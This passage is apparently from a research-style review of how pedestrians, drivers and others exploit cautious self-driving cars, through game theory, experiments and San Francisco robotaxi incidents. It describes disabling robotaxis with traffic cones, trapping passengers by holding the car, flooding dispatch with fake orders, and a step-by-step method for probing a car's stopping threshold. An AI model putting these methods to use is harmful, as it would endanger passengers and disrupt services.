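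In a million simulated encounters with each kind of car, pedestrians crossed more often in front of self-driving cars than human-driven ones. Some of that difference comes from the assumption that human drivers average 50 km/h and self-driving cars 30 km/h. A slower car with quicker reactions would encourage people to cross even if nobody were trying to exploit it.

### Crash rules and helmets

A published rule for unavoidable crashes would create a different incentive. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) considered a car that chooses the path with the least expected damage, which it calculates by multiplying the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If such a car had to hit one of two motorcyclists, it would choose the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. Goodall thought many people would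 find this unfair because those who had paid for safety would become the targets.

Lin suggested that some riders might stop wearing helmets so that the cars would not be programmed to hit them. Car buyers might likewise avoid brands known for safety, such as Volvo. Both authors were discussing hypothetical designs.

If a self-driving car that must hit one of two motorcyclists chooses the one wearing a helmet, riders have an incentive in principle to go without one, but it is probably very weak. Suppose, for illustration, that a helmet reduces the risk of dying in a crash by 40%. Riding without one would be safer only if the rule raised a helmeted rider's chance of a crash by more than two-thirds. Such emergencies are surely too rare to raise it that much, so a well-informed rider would keep the helmet on, though a rider who had heard only that the cars aim for helmets might take it off.

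Residents can learn that robotaxis stop at crosswalks by watching them every day. Hardly anyone would see enough forced choices between motorcyclists to work out the rule a car follows, so publishing that rule matters more.

### Weak points in the argument

Some popular versions of the argument get the game theory wrong. *Nothing to fear?* (Thompson and Read, 2019) compared one payoff table for a human driver with another for a self-driving car. A post on an economics blog, *Autonomous cars, pedestrians, and the game of chicken* (2019), objects that in the first table the driver does best by going even when the pedestrian also goes, and that in the second the pedestrian does best by going even when the car does not stop.

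In the post's corrected table, whoever goes first gets 3 and the one who waits gets 1. If both wait, they get nothing, and if both go, the pedestrian loses 5 and the car loses 3. This is the ordinary game of Chicken, and the pedestrian's best reply to a car that always waits is still to go, so Thompson and Read's conclusion still holds. The corrected scores aren't realistic measurements either, because in the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, they would collide in one encounter out of seven.

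A more serious problem is that no car can always stop. Goodall points out that even perfect sensing cannot guarantee safety among people and vehicles that move unpredictably, and real sensors also fail. Futurism reported that a Waymo robotaxi struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica in early 2026. The risk also depends heavily on distance. A car that is working perfectly may still hit someone who steps out within its stopping distance, so it is dangerous to assume the same tiny p for every gap.

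People also have to know which cars are self-driving. Michieli and Badia assume they can tell, because such cars will probably look quite different. If pedestrians can't tell, the chance of a collision is an average over all the cars that might be approaching. Suppose again that one human driver in 1,000 would fail to stop and that self-driving cars never fail. More than 99% of the cars would have to be self-driving to bring the average below 1 in 100,000. Millard-Ball said in The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016) that asserting one's right of way becomes worthwhile once there are enough self-driving cars on the street. Even a pedestrian who recognises a robotaxi may have to cross in front of a human driver in the next lane.

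Thompson and Read were also developing simulations of streets shared by self-driving and human-driven cars. In the full text of their article, which Billington (2019) republished as *How humans and animals might ruin the autonomous vehicle utopia*, they warned that inconsistent behaviour between the two could cause more crashes during the transition.

Companies can also make their cars less deferential. The blog post *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers* quotes the Wall Street Journal's Katherine Bindley, who described Waymo's cars as bending traffic laws and "getting impatient with pedestrians". But pedestrians have little reason to wait if the cars still stop for them. A developer suggested that cars lurch towards people to scare them off. Paul Hansen, a magazine editor who interviewed Millard-Ball, expected this to work a few times, until pedestrians learned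 that the cars wouldn't hit them.

Real encounters also differ from the models. *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium* (Kalantari, Yang and colleagues, 2023) casts doubt on figures such as 5/U, which require both sides to choose at random at exactly the right rates. The prediction for a car that always stops is less doubtful, because the pedestrian does not have to guess what the car will do.

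People respond to more than rules and probabilities. *Explaining human interactions on the road* attributes road behaviour to more mental processes than any existing computer model covers. One of the simplest influences is the car's visible movement. In human data reproduced in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), people started crossing sooner when a car braked earlier and stopped farther away. A pedestrian who waits to see the car slow down may know nothing about the rule behind the braking.

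Habit and courtesy also affect whether pedestrians go first. Millard-Ball told The Register that some people would let self-driving cars through. Someone who has looked both ways since childhood may keep waiting for cars that would have stopped. In the Chicken example, going first saves only 5 seconds, so a pedestrian who would rather lose 5 seconds than seem rude has a good reason to wait, even for a car certain to stop.

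## Do people take advantage of cautious vehicles in experiments and surveys?

Game theory predicts that people will go first whenever they are sure a car will yield. Researchers have tested this with questionnaires, games played for money, driving simulators, disguised cars and recordings of real traffic. The effect is clearest in studies where nobody can get hurt. On real roads it looks smaller, and it is harder to tell exploitation from good judgement.

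### What people say they would do

In *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) gave an eleven-item questionnaire to 998 drivers in China and South Korea. Overall, the drivers reported a stronger intention to bully automated vehicles than to bully human drivers. Men reported a stronger intention to drive aggressively than women, younger drivers than older ones, and Chinese drivers than Korean ones. These differences concern aggressive driving in general, so they do not show that any of these groups singles out self-driving cars.

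Answers like these are weak evidence of behaviour because drivers can say they would cut in without risking frightened passengers or a damaged car.

The best-known questionnaire for pedestrians measures how receptive they are to self-driving cars, which is slightly different from whether they would take advantage of them. Deb, Strawderman and colleagues (2017), in *Development and validation of a questionnaire to assess pedestrian receptivity*, tested 16 questions online on 482 people in the United States, aged 18 to 71. The questions cover safety, interaction and compatibility. Those on interaction cover how safe someone would feel crossing in front of a self-driving car. A person who would feel safe might still wait their turn, so a high score does not necessarily mean they intend to game the car.

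In *Wait or cross?*, Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing an actual decision. They showed 603 people virtual-reality videos of automated trucks driving in convoy and asked them to choose a gap to cross through. On average, people watched about five gaps and chose one lasting 5.35 seconds. Those who often broke traffic rules chose shorter gaps, and those who trusted automated trucks more saw less risk in crossing. But all the trucks were automated, so the results don't show whether the same people would have waited longer for human drivers.

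### Games played for money

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments in which almost 2,000 participants played economic games, where a player's choice affects how much the player earns. Each person played once, against either an anonymous human or an AI agent that imitated human players' choices.

In the study's Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the partner gets nothing. The second player is in much the same position as a pedestrian watching a car that has already stopped, because the other side has committed itself and taking advantage carries no risk. 75% of second players chose 70 points each when their partner was human, compared with 34% when it was an AI agent.

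The game of Chicken more closely resembles an encounter at a crossing where neither side has moved yet. Players got 70 points each if both gave way and nothing if neither did. If only one gave way, that player got 20 and the other 100. Sixty-nine percent of players gave way to a human, compared with 56% to an AI agent. Their expectations of the two were similar, with 67% expecting the human to give way and 70% expecting the AI agent to.

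With these payoffs, going first earns more on average against any opponent who gives way more than 40% of the time. A purely selfish player who shared the majority's expectation would therefore have gone first against both humans and machines. Most players instead held back even when it cost them money, though less so against machines. In another of the games, players who exploited a kind AI agent also reported less guilt than those who exploited a kind human.

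A wish to beat the machine does not explain the difference, because players cooperated at similar rates with human and machine partners in the Stag Hunt, a game in which taking advantage of a cooperative partner lowers a player's own earnings.

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, had 600 people in Japan play two of the games and compared them with the earlier American players. The table gives the share of players who cooperated.

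| Game | Country | With a human | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust, second player | Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | United States | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | United States | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last move | United States | 43% | 22% |

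The ten-point difference in the Japanese Trust game could be chance. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese players who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans. Liu and colleagues found the opposite tendency in China and South Korea, though they used a questionnaire about driving rather than a game about money, so the difference between Japanese and American players should not be read as one between East Asia and the West.

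The Chicken result matters most for traffic, but it is one of the less secure results. Karpus and colleagues got a p-value of 0.025 using a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the direction they predicted. A two-sided test of the same figures gives a value just above the usual limit of 0.05. When they ran Chicken again with 214 new players and different descriptions of the AI agent, more people cooperated. The researchers attributed this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to players being more cautious and cooperative during the pandemic. The Trust result held up in the repeat experiments.

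The stakes were also tiny. Each point was worth two cents, so a player who "collided" in Chicken earned 40 cents less than they would have by giving way, whereas someone who misjudges a real car can be seriously injured.

Psychologists disagree about how people treat machines. According to Liu (2022), some think people apply the manners they use with each other to computers without thinking about it, while others think people notice that a machine is not a person and adjust. The American games support the second view. But *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation in groups of humans and AI agents depended on how the members behaved, not on which of them were machines. Meeting a car at a crossing is usually a one-to-one encounter, so the two-player games are probably the better guide.

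### Merging in a simulator

Driving simulators add speed and time pressure but still involve no danger. Trende, Unni and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations*, had 17 people in Germany choose whether to merge ahead of human-driven or highly automated cars. When participants were in a hurry, they accepted gaps ahead of the automated cars more readily than gaps ahead of the human-driven ones. Trende and colleagues had predicted this because they expected drivers to exploit the automated cars' defensive programming.

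A simulator study by TRL, a British transport research organisation, gave less clear results. Drivers at a junction pulled into smaller gaps when the traffic contained more automated vehicles, but whether the vehicle they pulled out in front of was automated or human-driven made no significant difference. Drivers trying to exploit self-driving cars should have singled out those cars. TRL's drivers seem instead to have relaxed, or to have responded to some change in the traffic as a whole.

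People sometimes become more careful around automated vehicles. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment by Sultana and Hassan (2024), in which 42 people merged near convoys of automated trucks. When they could recognise the convoys, their time to collision was 20% longer and their speed varied about 32% less. Merging with a convoy of trucks is intimidating, which may explain the result better than drivers' beliefs about the software.

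### A disguised car on a Dutch road

In a disguised-driver study, a human drives a car that looks self-driving. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (2022), Soni, Reddy and colleagues put a fake lidar and a "Self-driving" sticker on a Toyota Prius and took them off between runs. The same professional driver drove the same way every time, so any difference in how people responded came from the car's appearance.

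In July 2020, eighteen men repeatedly encountered the Prius on a straight, quiet road. As it approached at 40 km/h, each man held up a hand and lowered it at the last moment he would still have pulled out in front of the car. The men accepted significantly shorter gaps when the car looked self-driving. They also pulled back in closer ahead of it after overtaking, which is stronger evidence because they actually did this rather than signalling what they would do. When they followed the car, whether it looked self-driving made no significant difference.

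The sample limits how widely these results apply. All the participants were men, most had advanced degrees and two-thirds worked in science, technology or engineering. The researchers also showed them pictures of both versions of the car beforehand, so the participants could have guessed the purpose of the experiment.

Even the bolder drivers left plenty of room. In one group of men, the shortest acceptable gap averaged 7.59 seconds towards the end of the experiment. At 40 km/h that is about 84 metres, almost five times the 17.9 metres a car would need to stop, using the earlier values, so these men were not relying on the Prius to brake hard.

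Soni and colleagues also reviewed earlier work and found no consensus on whether pedestrians and cyclists behave differently when they can recognise a self-driving car. Some people do react strongly, and *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020) gives examples from disguised-driver studies of "griefing", a term from online gaming for harassing other players. These examples don't show how common griefing is.

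### Robotaxis and shuttles in real traffic

The largest comparison uses Waymo's own recordings. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 scenes of about nine seconds each. Human drivers cut in ahead of the Waymo car 706 times and ahead of other human-driven cars nearby 3,172 times. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres ahead of the human-driven cars. When the researchers compared only events at similar speeds, the difference shrank from 2.0 to 1.7 metres.

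That shift is modest. If one cut-in ahead of the Waymo car and one ahead of a human driver were picked at random, the one ahead of the Waymo car would have the shorter gap about 57 times in 100. The closest cut-ins, with gaps under five metres, were less common ahead of the Waymo car (9.1%) than ahead of human drivers (14.4%).

The shorter gaps were not necessarily more dangerous either, because they would have grown faster. A typical driver was going 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car when cutting in front of it, compared with 3.8 km/h faster when cutting in front of a human-driven car. If nobody changed speed, a gap of 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car would grow by 1.9 metres a second and a gap of 9.57 metres in front of a human-driven car by 1.1, so the gaps would be equal after 2.3 seconds. Alhuraish and colleagues take the higher speed as a sign that drivers expect the Waymo car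 to accommodate them, but the drivers may simply have been passing a slow car.

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter gaps. Drivers may be gaming the car, deliberately taking the space because they expect it to yield. Or they may have learned that it brakes smoothly and reliably, and accept a shorter gap because the risk is lower. The recordings cannot show which explanation is right, because they do not reveal what drivers intended or whether they noticed that the car was self-driving. Waymo cars also tend to leave more room ahead, which may have affected the gaps directly.

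The study doesn't show whether drivers target Waymo cars when they cut in. Each scene has one Waymo car and often many others, so the larger number of cut-ins on human drivers means little. The recordings come from a dataset that its creators described in 2021, well before robotaxis became common in many cities.

The best-known street evidence on pedestrians and cyclists comes from slow automated shuttles. Madigan and colleagues (2019) analysed 22 hours of video from trials in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Where the road was wide enough, people mostly kept well away from the shuttles. On narrow stretches, some cyclists rode close beside them instead of waiting for them to pass. Women and older people were more cautious than men and younger people. Without matching video of human-driven shuttles, it is impossible to know how much automation affected this behaviour.

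### Has anyone told people the rule?

To test directly whether disclosure matters, researchers could tell one group a car's actual rule, for instance that it stops for anyone within five metres of its path, tell another group only that the car is self-driving, and compare how the two groups cross. No such experiment appears to have been published, so the claim that publishing a rule encourages gaming rests on theory and indirect evidence.

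The closest evidence comes from a second part of the Dutch experiment. Before the last three runs with the "self-driving" Prius, Soni and colleagues gave about half the men a written message that the car avoided risks "by driving very safely" and could accurately predict what others would do. The rest read that the car could not always detect its surroundings. After the reassuring message, the average acceptable gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds, and the drop between the runs just before and just after the message was statistically significant. After the warning, the average fell only from 6.72 to 6.54 seconds.

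The two groups of nine and eight men did not differ significantly from each other, before or after, so these figures do not clearly show an effect of information. The men who got the reassuring message also started with much longer gaps, which left more room for those gaps to shrink.

Vlakveld, van der Kint and Hagenzieker (2020) found a similar pattern in *Cyclists' intentions to yield for automated cars at intersections*, which used animated videos of junctions where the cyclist had the right of way. Participants who had first watched a negative video about automated cars yielded to them more often than those who had watched a positive one. This suggests that what people hear about the cars can change who goes first, though the participants who didn't yield weren't gaming the cars, because they already had priority.

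Both messages addressed the general belief that self-driving cars are safe or unsafe, and neither contained a distance, a time or a condition. A reassuring advertisement might make people bolder than a table of thresholds would, and the exact values might add almost nothing for someone who already believes the car will stop. The values might even make people more careful if they include the distance at which the car can't stop.

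A proper test would need many more people. Suppose half of the people who didn't know the rule would step out, and knowing it raised that to 60%. Researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Does the effect grow with experience?

If people learn a car's rule by watching it, they should become bolder as robotaxis become familiar. Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, studied the start of that process on a street in China. Thirty-three local residents spent 20 minutes walking back and forth over a zebra crossing without traffic lights. Ordinary traffic and commercial robotaxis used the road, and a car from the robotaxi company Pony.ai drove past repeatedly.

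Chang and colleagues report that trust in the cars rose, most of all among people who felt comfortable crossing in front of them. Pedestrians who described themselves as error-prone trusted the cars more, and the researchers suggest this is because the cars responded safely whenever these pedestrians made a mistake. Careless pedestrians could learn from this that being careless has no consequences.

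But the study measured trust with a questionnaire and did not report whether people began to accept shorter gaps. The researchers told participants to cross as many times as possible, which people rarely do on a normal street, and made no comparison with human drivers. One key estimate in the published table does not match its test statistic, so the size of the change is uncertain.

Trust and boldness seem to go together. In the Dutch experiment, men with more trust in the "self-driving" Prius accepted shorter gaps, with correlations of about −0.34 among the more aggressive drivers and −0.37 among the less aggressive ones. But the less aggressive drivers showed nearly the same correlation when the car looked ordinary, so part of the link is probably general confidence in approaching cars.

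Almost all the other evidence comes from single encounters or single sessions. Karpus and colleagues chose one-off games to keep reputation from affecting the results. They cite earlier experiments with repeated games, in which cooperation collapsed once people knew that their partner was a machine. The same could happen in cities where residents meet the same fleet every day, but the players in those experiments, too, risked only small sums.

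The games are the most convincing evidence that many people feel less obliged to be fair to a machine. The Waymo recordings are the best evidence of how much drivers change their behaviour in traffic. They suggest a change of a couple of metres, which may not come from drivers taking advantage of the cars. There seems to be no comparable measurement for pedestrians around robotaxis. Researchers could get one by filming the same crossings before a robotaxi service opens and again a year later, and comparing how people step out in front of robotaxis and ordinary cars.

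## What have people done to self-driving cars on public roads?

Outside experiments, the evidence consists of news reports, passengers' videos and a few official documents. The cases run from a Google test in 2009 to an attack on a Waymo in May 2026. Few resemble the theory, in which a pedestrian wants to save five seconds. Most people who held a car in place on purpose wanted to frighten a passenger, make a political point or amuse themselves.

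### Google's test cars, 2009 and 2015

In 2009, one of Google's test cars, from the project that later became Waymo, could not get through a four-way stop. The car waited for the other drivers to stop completely before going, but they kept inching forward to gain an advantage, according to The Irish Times' *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google*.

The drivers didn't need to know anything about the car's software. People also creep forward at stop signs when the other car has a human driver, and a human in the Google car would probably have crept forward too. The other drivers took priority from the car, but they seem to have driven as they always did, so they were hardly gaming its rule.

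Google had programmed its cars to stop completely at stop signs, brake at even minor threats and never cross a double yellow line. Fortune (2015) reported that the company now wanted them to drive more like people, which included creeping at stop signs and pausing less often. Chris Urmson, who led the project, called the prototypes "a little more cautious than they need to be". Google also had a safety reason for the change. In 12 of the cars' 16 minor accidents, a human driver had rear-ended the Google car, possibly because it was driving too cautiously.

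That summer a cyclist in Austin, Texas, unintentionally held up a Google car at a four-way stop. The car had arrived a fraction of a second earlier and had the right of way. According to The Robot Report, the cyclist did not want to unclip from the pedals and so balanced on the spot, a manoeuvre called a track stand. After several seconds the car began to move, but it stopped at once when the bicycle rolled forward an inch, and this happened repeatedly, according to a forum post quoted by road.cc. Kastrenakes, in *Google's self-driving cars might be too good at braking for cyclists*, puts the standoff at about two minutes, during which neither the car nor the bicycle moved more than a few inches.

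The software presumably treated each small roll of the bike as the start of a crossing. The cyclist gained nothing from this, but anyone who read the cyclist's account could have repeated the manoeuvre on purpose. Google welcomed the incident as a lesson in how cyclists behave. Soon afterwards Dmitri Dolgov, the project's principal engineer, said the company was working to make its cars "more aggressive", according to a later road.cc article.

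### A circle of salt, 2017

The artist James Bridle based a trap on a public traffic rule. Where a solid line runs beside a dashed one, a driver may cross from the dashed side but not from the solid side. In a parking lot near Mount Parnassus in Greece, Bridle used salt to draw this marking in a circle around a car, with the solid line on the inside. A car that always obeyed road markings could enter the circle but not leave it.

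Science Gallery London's *Autonomous Trap 001* explains that Bridle built the car and wrote its software. The work therefore illustrates an idea but is not evidence about commercial cars, and it did not take place on a public road. It could also be classed as either gaming a rule or deceiving a sensor. If the car's cameras detect the lines correctly and the planner obeys them, the trap exploits a traffic rule. But *Cover's comment*, a note on the work in the journal Tecnoscienza, describes the circle as confusing the car's vision system. The lines are also made of salt rather than paint, and a human driver would notice the difference and drive over them.

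### Traffic cones in San Francisco, 2023

In the summer of 2023, Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that campaigns against cars and for cycling, walking and public transport, discovered that a robotaxi stops if someone puts a traffic cone on its hood. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reported that the group demonstrated the method in a TikTok video. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was then Waymo's main rival in the city.

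The method needed little preparation. On Saturday 8 July, four members met in a park at about 9:30 p.m., each with a bicycle and several with cones in their front baskets. By 10:40 they had reached their third and last car of the night, according to Mission Local (2023). A spokesman for the group said they rode around the cars' main routes and waited. KION reported that they had stopped dozens of cars in two weeks, and that each car stayed stuck until a technician came.

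Neither company answered when KQED asked, for *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, why a cone on the hood stops the car. A likely explanation is a low-level safety system like the one Camara and Fox describe, which stops the car for anything very close. A cone on the hood moves with the car, so the car cannot steer around it or reverse away from it, and there is no driver to take it off.

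The activists wanted attention before the California Public Utilities Commission voted on expanding robotaxi services, which it regulates. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reported that they drew millions of views online. The commission still voted 3–1 to let both companies carry paying passengers at all hours.

The direct effect on the fleets was small. Cruise ran about 300 cars in the city at night and Waymo about 100. If "dozens" means 50, the group stopped three or four cars a night, or roughly 1% of those on the road. Waymo called the protest "vandalism" and Cruise pointed to the free rides it gave late-night workers, but neither company promised in its reply to change its cars.

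### Passengers held in place, 2024 and 2025

One Saturday morning in September 2024, a Waymo stopped for a red light at Mission and Ninth streets in San Francisco with a woman in the front passenger seat. A man walked up and "stood in front of it so that it would come to a complete stop", as she put it in the AI Incident Database's *Report 4323* (2024). He and a second man demanded her phone number. According to KQED, her video shows both men in front of the car, gesturing to her. Futurism reported that they gave up and left after a few minutes.

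The passenger could only infer the man's purpose, but her inference fits what he did next. The car had already stopped, and he needed no technical knowledge, only the belief that it would not start again with a person in its way.

Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* described two other videos from that autumn that are harder to classify. In one, graffiti writers surround a stopped Waymo and draw on it while a man and his dog sit inside. In the other, a man tries the door handle of a Waymo waiting at a red light, pulls out a knife, then shrugs and walks away. The graffiti writers relied on the car remaining stopped, but the man with the knife may have taken advantage only of the red light.

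Gazetteer SF could find no report at the time of anyone violently assaulting or robbing a robotaxi passenger. Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told the paper that a human driver is also "the captain of the ship". A driver who sees someone with a knife can run a red light or swerve around the person, but a robotaxi's software, he argued, only navigates traffic.

In May 2025, five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo in Los Angeles and forced it to stop. They banged on the windows and demanded that the passenger, the speaker and author Anders Sorman-Nilsson, open up. After about five minutes they gave up and rode away, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article. This case is closer to robbery than the earlier ones, and it took more nerve because the car was moving when the men closed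 in.

Sorman-Nilsson still felt safe. He thought a human driver might have panicked, made matters worse or had him hand over his wallet, and he knew that the car's cameras were recording the men. The woman whose phone number the two men had demanded had felt like "a sitting duck", but she also concluded that Waymo was safer than a ride-hailing service.

### Fifty cars in a dead end, July 2025

Riley Walz, a 23-year-old software engineer, gathered 50 people on what he called San Francisco's longest dead-end street, and they all ordered a Waymo at the same time. The cars arrived, but nobody got in. Walz called this the first Waymo "DDoS", after the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a system with requests until it can't serve anyone.

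The cars piled up, and Waymo disabled rides in the immediate area (Bedigan, 2025) until the next morning (Fortune, 2026). After Walz revealed the stunt in October, SFist (2025) reported that each participant had paid a $5 no-show fee. Shutting down the service in one part of the city for a night cost the group about $250 in total.

The group used Waymo's dispatch rule, not a decision threshold or any other driving rule. Under the dispatch rule, a car comes to whoever orders one, as every customer knows. The prank also relied on the street being a dead end, which cars have to turn round to leave. As with the cones, people found an input that the company had designed for normal use or for safety, and supplied it where no sensible customer or road user would.

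### Two attacks in San Francisco, 2026

In January 2026, Doug Fulop was riding home in a Waymo with two other passengers when a man crossed in front of the car, doubled back and began to scream. The man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. Fulop called Waymo. Its staff told him they would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby.

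The attack lasted about six minutes. Bystanders started to cheer the man on, which distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to drive off. According to the Star, a police report supported Fulop's account. The car evidently needed clear space before it would move, and the attacker gave it that space by accident. Had he known the rule, he could have stayed close and prolonged the attack, though he was probably too enraged to be thinking about rules.

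On 9 May, two men stopped a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson at Pierce and Lombard streets. One of them grabbed the bumper, and the car stayed still while they smashed its windows and climbed on it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026). Remote staff again declined to move it. Watson said he was trapped for about ten minutes. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the police classed the incident as "malicious mischief" and that Waymo refused to give Watson its video.

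This case is relevant because a man kept the passenger within reach by holding the bumper. Smashing the window was plain vandalism. Calling Waymo's staff did not help because they followed much the same rule as the software, and they could hardly have done otherwise without risking the man's life.

Waymo had described its methods for such situations a few months earlier in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to the Public Utilities Commission. Waymo staff can play messages through outside speakers, including ones that ask people to back up because the car needs more space or warn that the authorities are coming. Riders can report an urgent need for help or sound the horn from a screen. Staff can move a car remotely only in very limited circumstances, such as to get it from a freeway lane to the shoulder, and only very slowly and over a very short distance.

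These measures put pressure on the person outside but do not change the rule. A horn may deter someone who wants a phone number, but it is less likely to deter two men who are already breaking the windscreen. Watson also said he could not sound it. Either the feature had not reached his car, he did not find it, or it failed.

Waymo also routes its fleet away from places where it expects trouble, such as parades. This keeps other cars away but doesn't help one that is already surrounded. It also didn't prevent trouble on 4 July 2026, when San Francisco's mayor wrote that Waymo cars had come to a standstill in traffic lanes by the end of the fireworks, although nobody there appears to have been trying to stop them.

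Remote staff are also few. Waymo (2026) said about 70 were on duty worldwide in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Koopman doubted that giving call-centre staff more power would solve the problem, because they would probably need more time to understand an attack than the passenger has. He suggested that a small team of crisis specialists with full control of the car might do better, though this would raise hard questions about who is responsible.

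### What the people knew

None of these accounts mentions anyone using a published decision threshold. The table gives the most likely source of each group's knowledge. Several of these are guesses, because reporters mostly spoke to the passengers, not the people outside the cars.

| Case | What held the car | How people probably knew | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-way stop, 2009 | Other drivers who never quite stopped | They did not know; they drove as usual | Not reported |
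| Track stand, 2015 | Small movements of a bicycle | By accident | About 2 minutes |
| Salt circle, 2017 | A road marking | Published traffic rules, and the artist's own software | Indefinitely, in principle |
| Cones, 2023 | An object on the hood | Discovery, then online videos | Until a technician came |
| Phone number, 2024 | A man standing in front | Watching, or a belief that the car would stay put | A few minutes |
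| E-bikes, 2025 | Five men around the car | Watching, or a belief that it would stop | About 5 minutes |
| Dead end, 2025 | Fifty orders through the app | Ordinary use of the service | Rides off until the next morning |
| Attack, January 2026 | A man close to the car | Perhaps no knowledge at all | About 6 minutes |
| Attack, May 2026 | A hand on the bumper | Unknown | About 10 minutes |

The salt circle comes closest to an exception, but it relied on a road marking, which involves no distance or time, and Bridle knew the car's software from writing it. The cones are the only real case of exact instructions spreading publicly. Safe Street Rebel, not Waymo or Cruise, published those instructions, which specified an object and where to put it.

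Knowing the exact thresholds would have helped the people in these cases little, because they stood at the bumper, where any plausible threshold would have kept the car still. The difference between four metres and five matters to someone who wants to hold a car from as far away as possible, or to stay out of its path. Waymo's filing now makes one relevant rule public. A car comes to a safe stop, or stays stopped, when it detects that someone has manipulated its outside sensors. A man in San Francisco had already tried covering the sensors of a stopped car in 2024, with passengers inside.

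Most of the cars that people deliberately held in place were already stopped or moving slowly. The e-bike riders are the clearest exception. Someone who steps up to a car at a red light does not have to trust its brakes, so its stopping distance hardly matters. The encounter is less like Chicken than like the second move in the Trust game, which a player makes after the other has already committed. The low speeds may explain why the documented cases so far involve frightened passengers and broken glass more often than people who misjudged a gap, although a pedestrian's misjudgment would probably be recorded as an ordinary crash.

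### How rare such events are

Waymo's spokeswoman called the January attack a "rare occurrence" but gave no rate in the article. Waymo made 15 million trips in 2025, so even several hundred such events would have been rare per trip. If, for illustration, hostile people held up one ride in 100,000, that would have meant 150 rides in 2025, or about five every week at half a million rides a week. Someone who takes four rides a week would have roughly a 1 in 480 chance of experiencing it in a year. Koopman called this "a scaling issue", because a problem that people hardly notice with 100 robotaxis is regularly in the news with 10,000.

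An average would also hide large differences between rides. Both 2026 attacks happened at night, and Fulop said he would avoid Waymo after dark unless it changed its policy.

News reports can't be used to estimate the missing rate, because they rely on viral videos, which are a biased sample. People film and share what is frightening or funny. A passenger has little reason to post about a teenager who deliberately dawdles in front of the car for ten seconds, so the mildest and probably most common form of gaming leaves almost no record. Passengers have just as little reason to post about drivers who cut in front of robotaxis. The cases since 2023 also come from San Francisco and Los Angeles, which have many robotaxis and many people with phones and social media followers.

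Older counts mix different kinds of incident. Safe Home Alabama's *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars*, a copy of a New York Times report, counts nearly two dozen attacks on driverless vehicles in Chandler, Arizona, over two years. In the first attack it describes, someone slashed a tyre on a van idling at a junction, which would have been just as easy with any other van.

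Official crash reports have the opposite weakness, because they describe what people did but not why. In July 2024, a Waymo leaving a parking garage in San Francisco stopped for a cyclist. According to the report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the cyclist passed in front, slowed, touched the stationary car, backed up slightly, dropped the bicycle and then fell. The cyclist may have dismounted clumsily, had a medical problem or staged the accident, and the sequence of movements isn't enough to tell which.

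## Would keeping the rules secret prevent the gaming?

Keeping the thresholds secret would not have stopped the people who surrounded robotaxis or put cones on them, because secrecy can't hide what people can find out by standing near the car.

### Finding a threshold on the street

Suppose a car stops for anyone standing within a certain distance of its path, and the company keeps that distance secret. Someone guesses that it is between 0 and 10 metres and wants to find it to within half a metre. The most efficient method is to halve the range with each try.

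Suppose the true threshold is 4 metres. The person first stands 5 metres from the path, and the car drives on. The next two cars stop when the person stands at 2.5 metres and then at 3.75. The two after that drive on when the person stands at 4.38 metres and then at 4.06. After these five encounters, the person knows that the threshold is between 3.75 and 4.06 metres. Each encounter halves the remaining range, so five reduce it from 10 metres to 10/2⁵, or 0.31 metres, wherever the threshold lies. Another five would reduce it to about a centimetre.

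Results are less clear in real traffic. A car may stop for a cyclist the person has not noticed, or drive on because its sensors detected the person late. If each result has a 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all five are right is only about one in three. If the person stands at each spot nine times and goes by the majority result, that chance rises to about 90%, but this takes 45 encounters.

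The threshold may also depend on the situation. If it differs for each combination of three speeds, day or night, and crosswalk or open road, someone trying to learn the rules would have to find 12 values. With a planner like Autoware's, which compares arrival times, knowing a distance would not be enough to predict what the car will do. Rules would be even harder to work out if the car varied its behaviour at random.

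Software updates can change the threshold, but someone who knows the old value doesn't have to start again. In the example, two encounters, at 3.75 and 4.06 metres, would show whether the threshold still lies between them, if the results are clear.

People can also share the work of finding the rules. One group in San Francisco discovered that a cone on the hood disables a robotaxi, and everyone who watched its video learned this too. The table shows how long one person working alone would need if a robotaxi passed every ten minutes.

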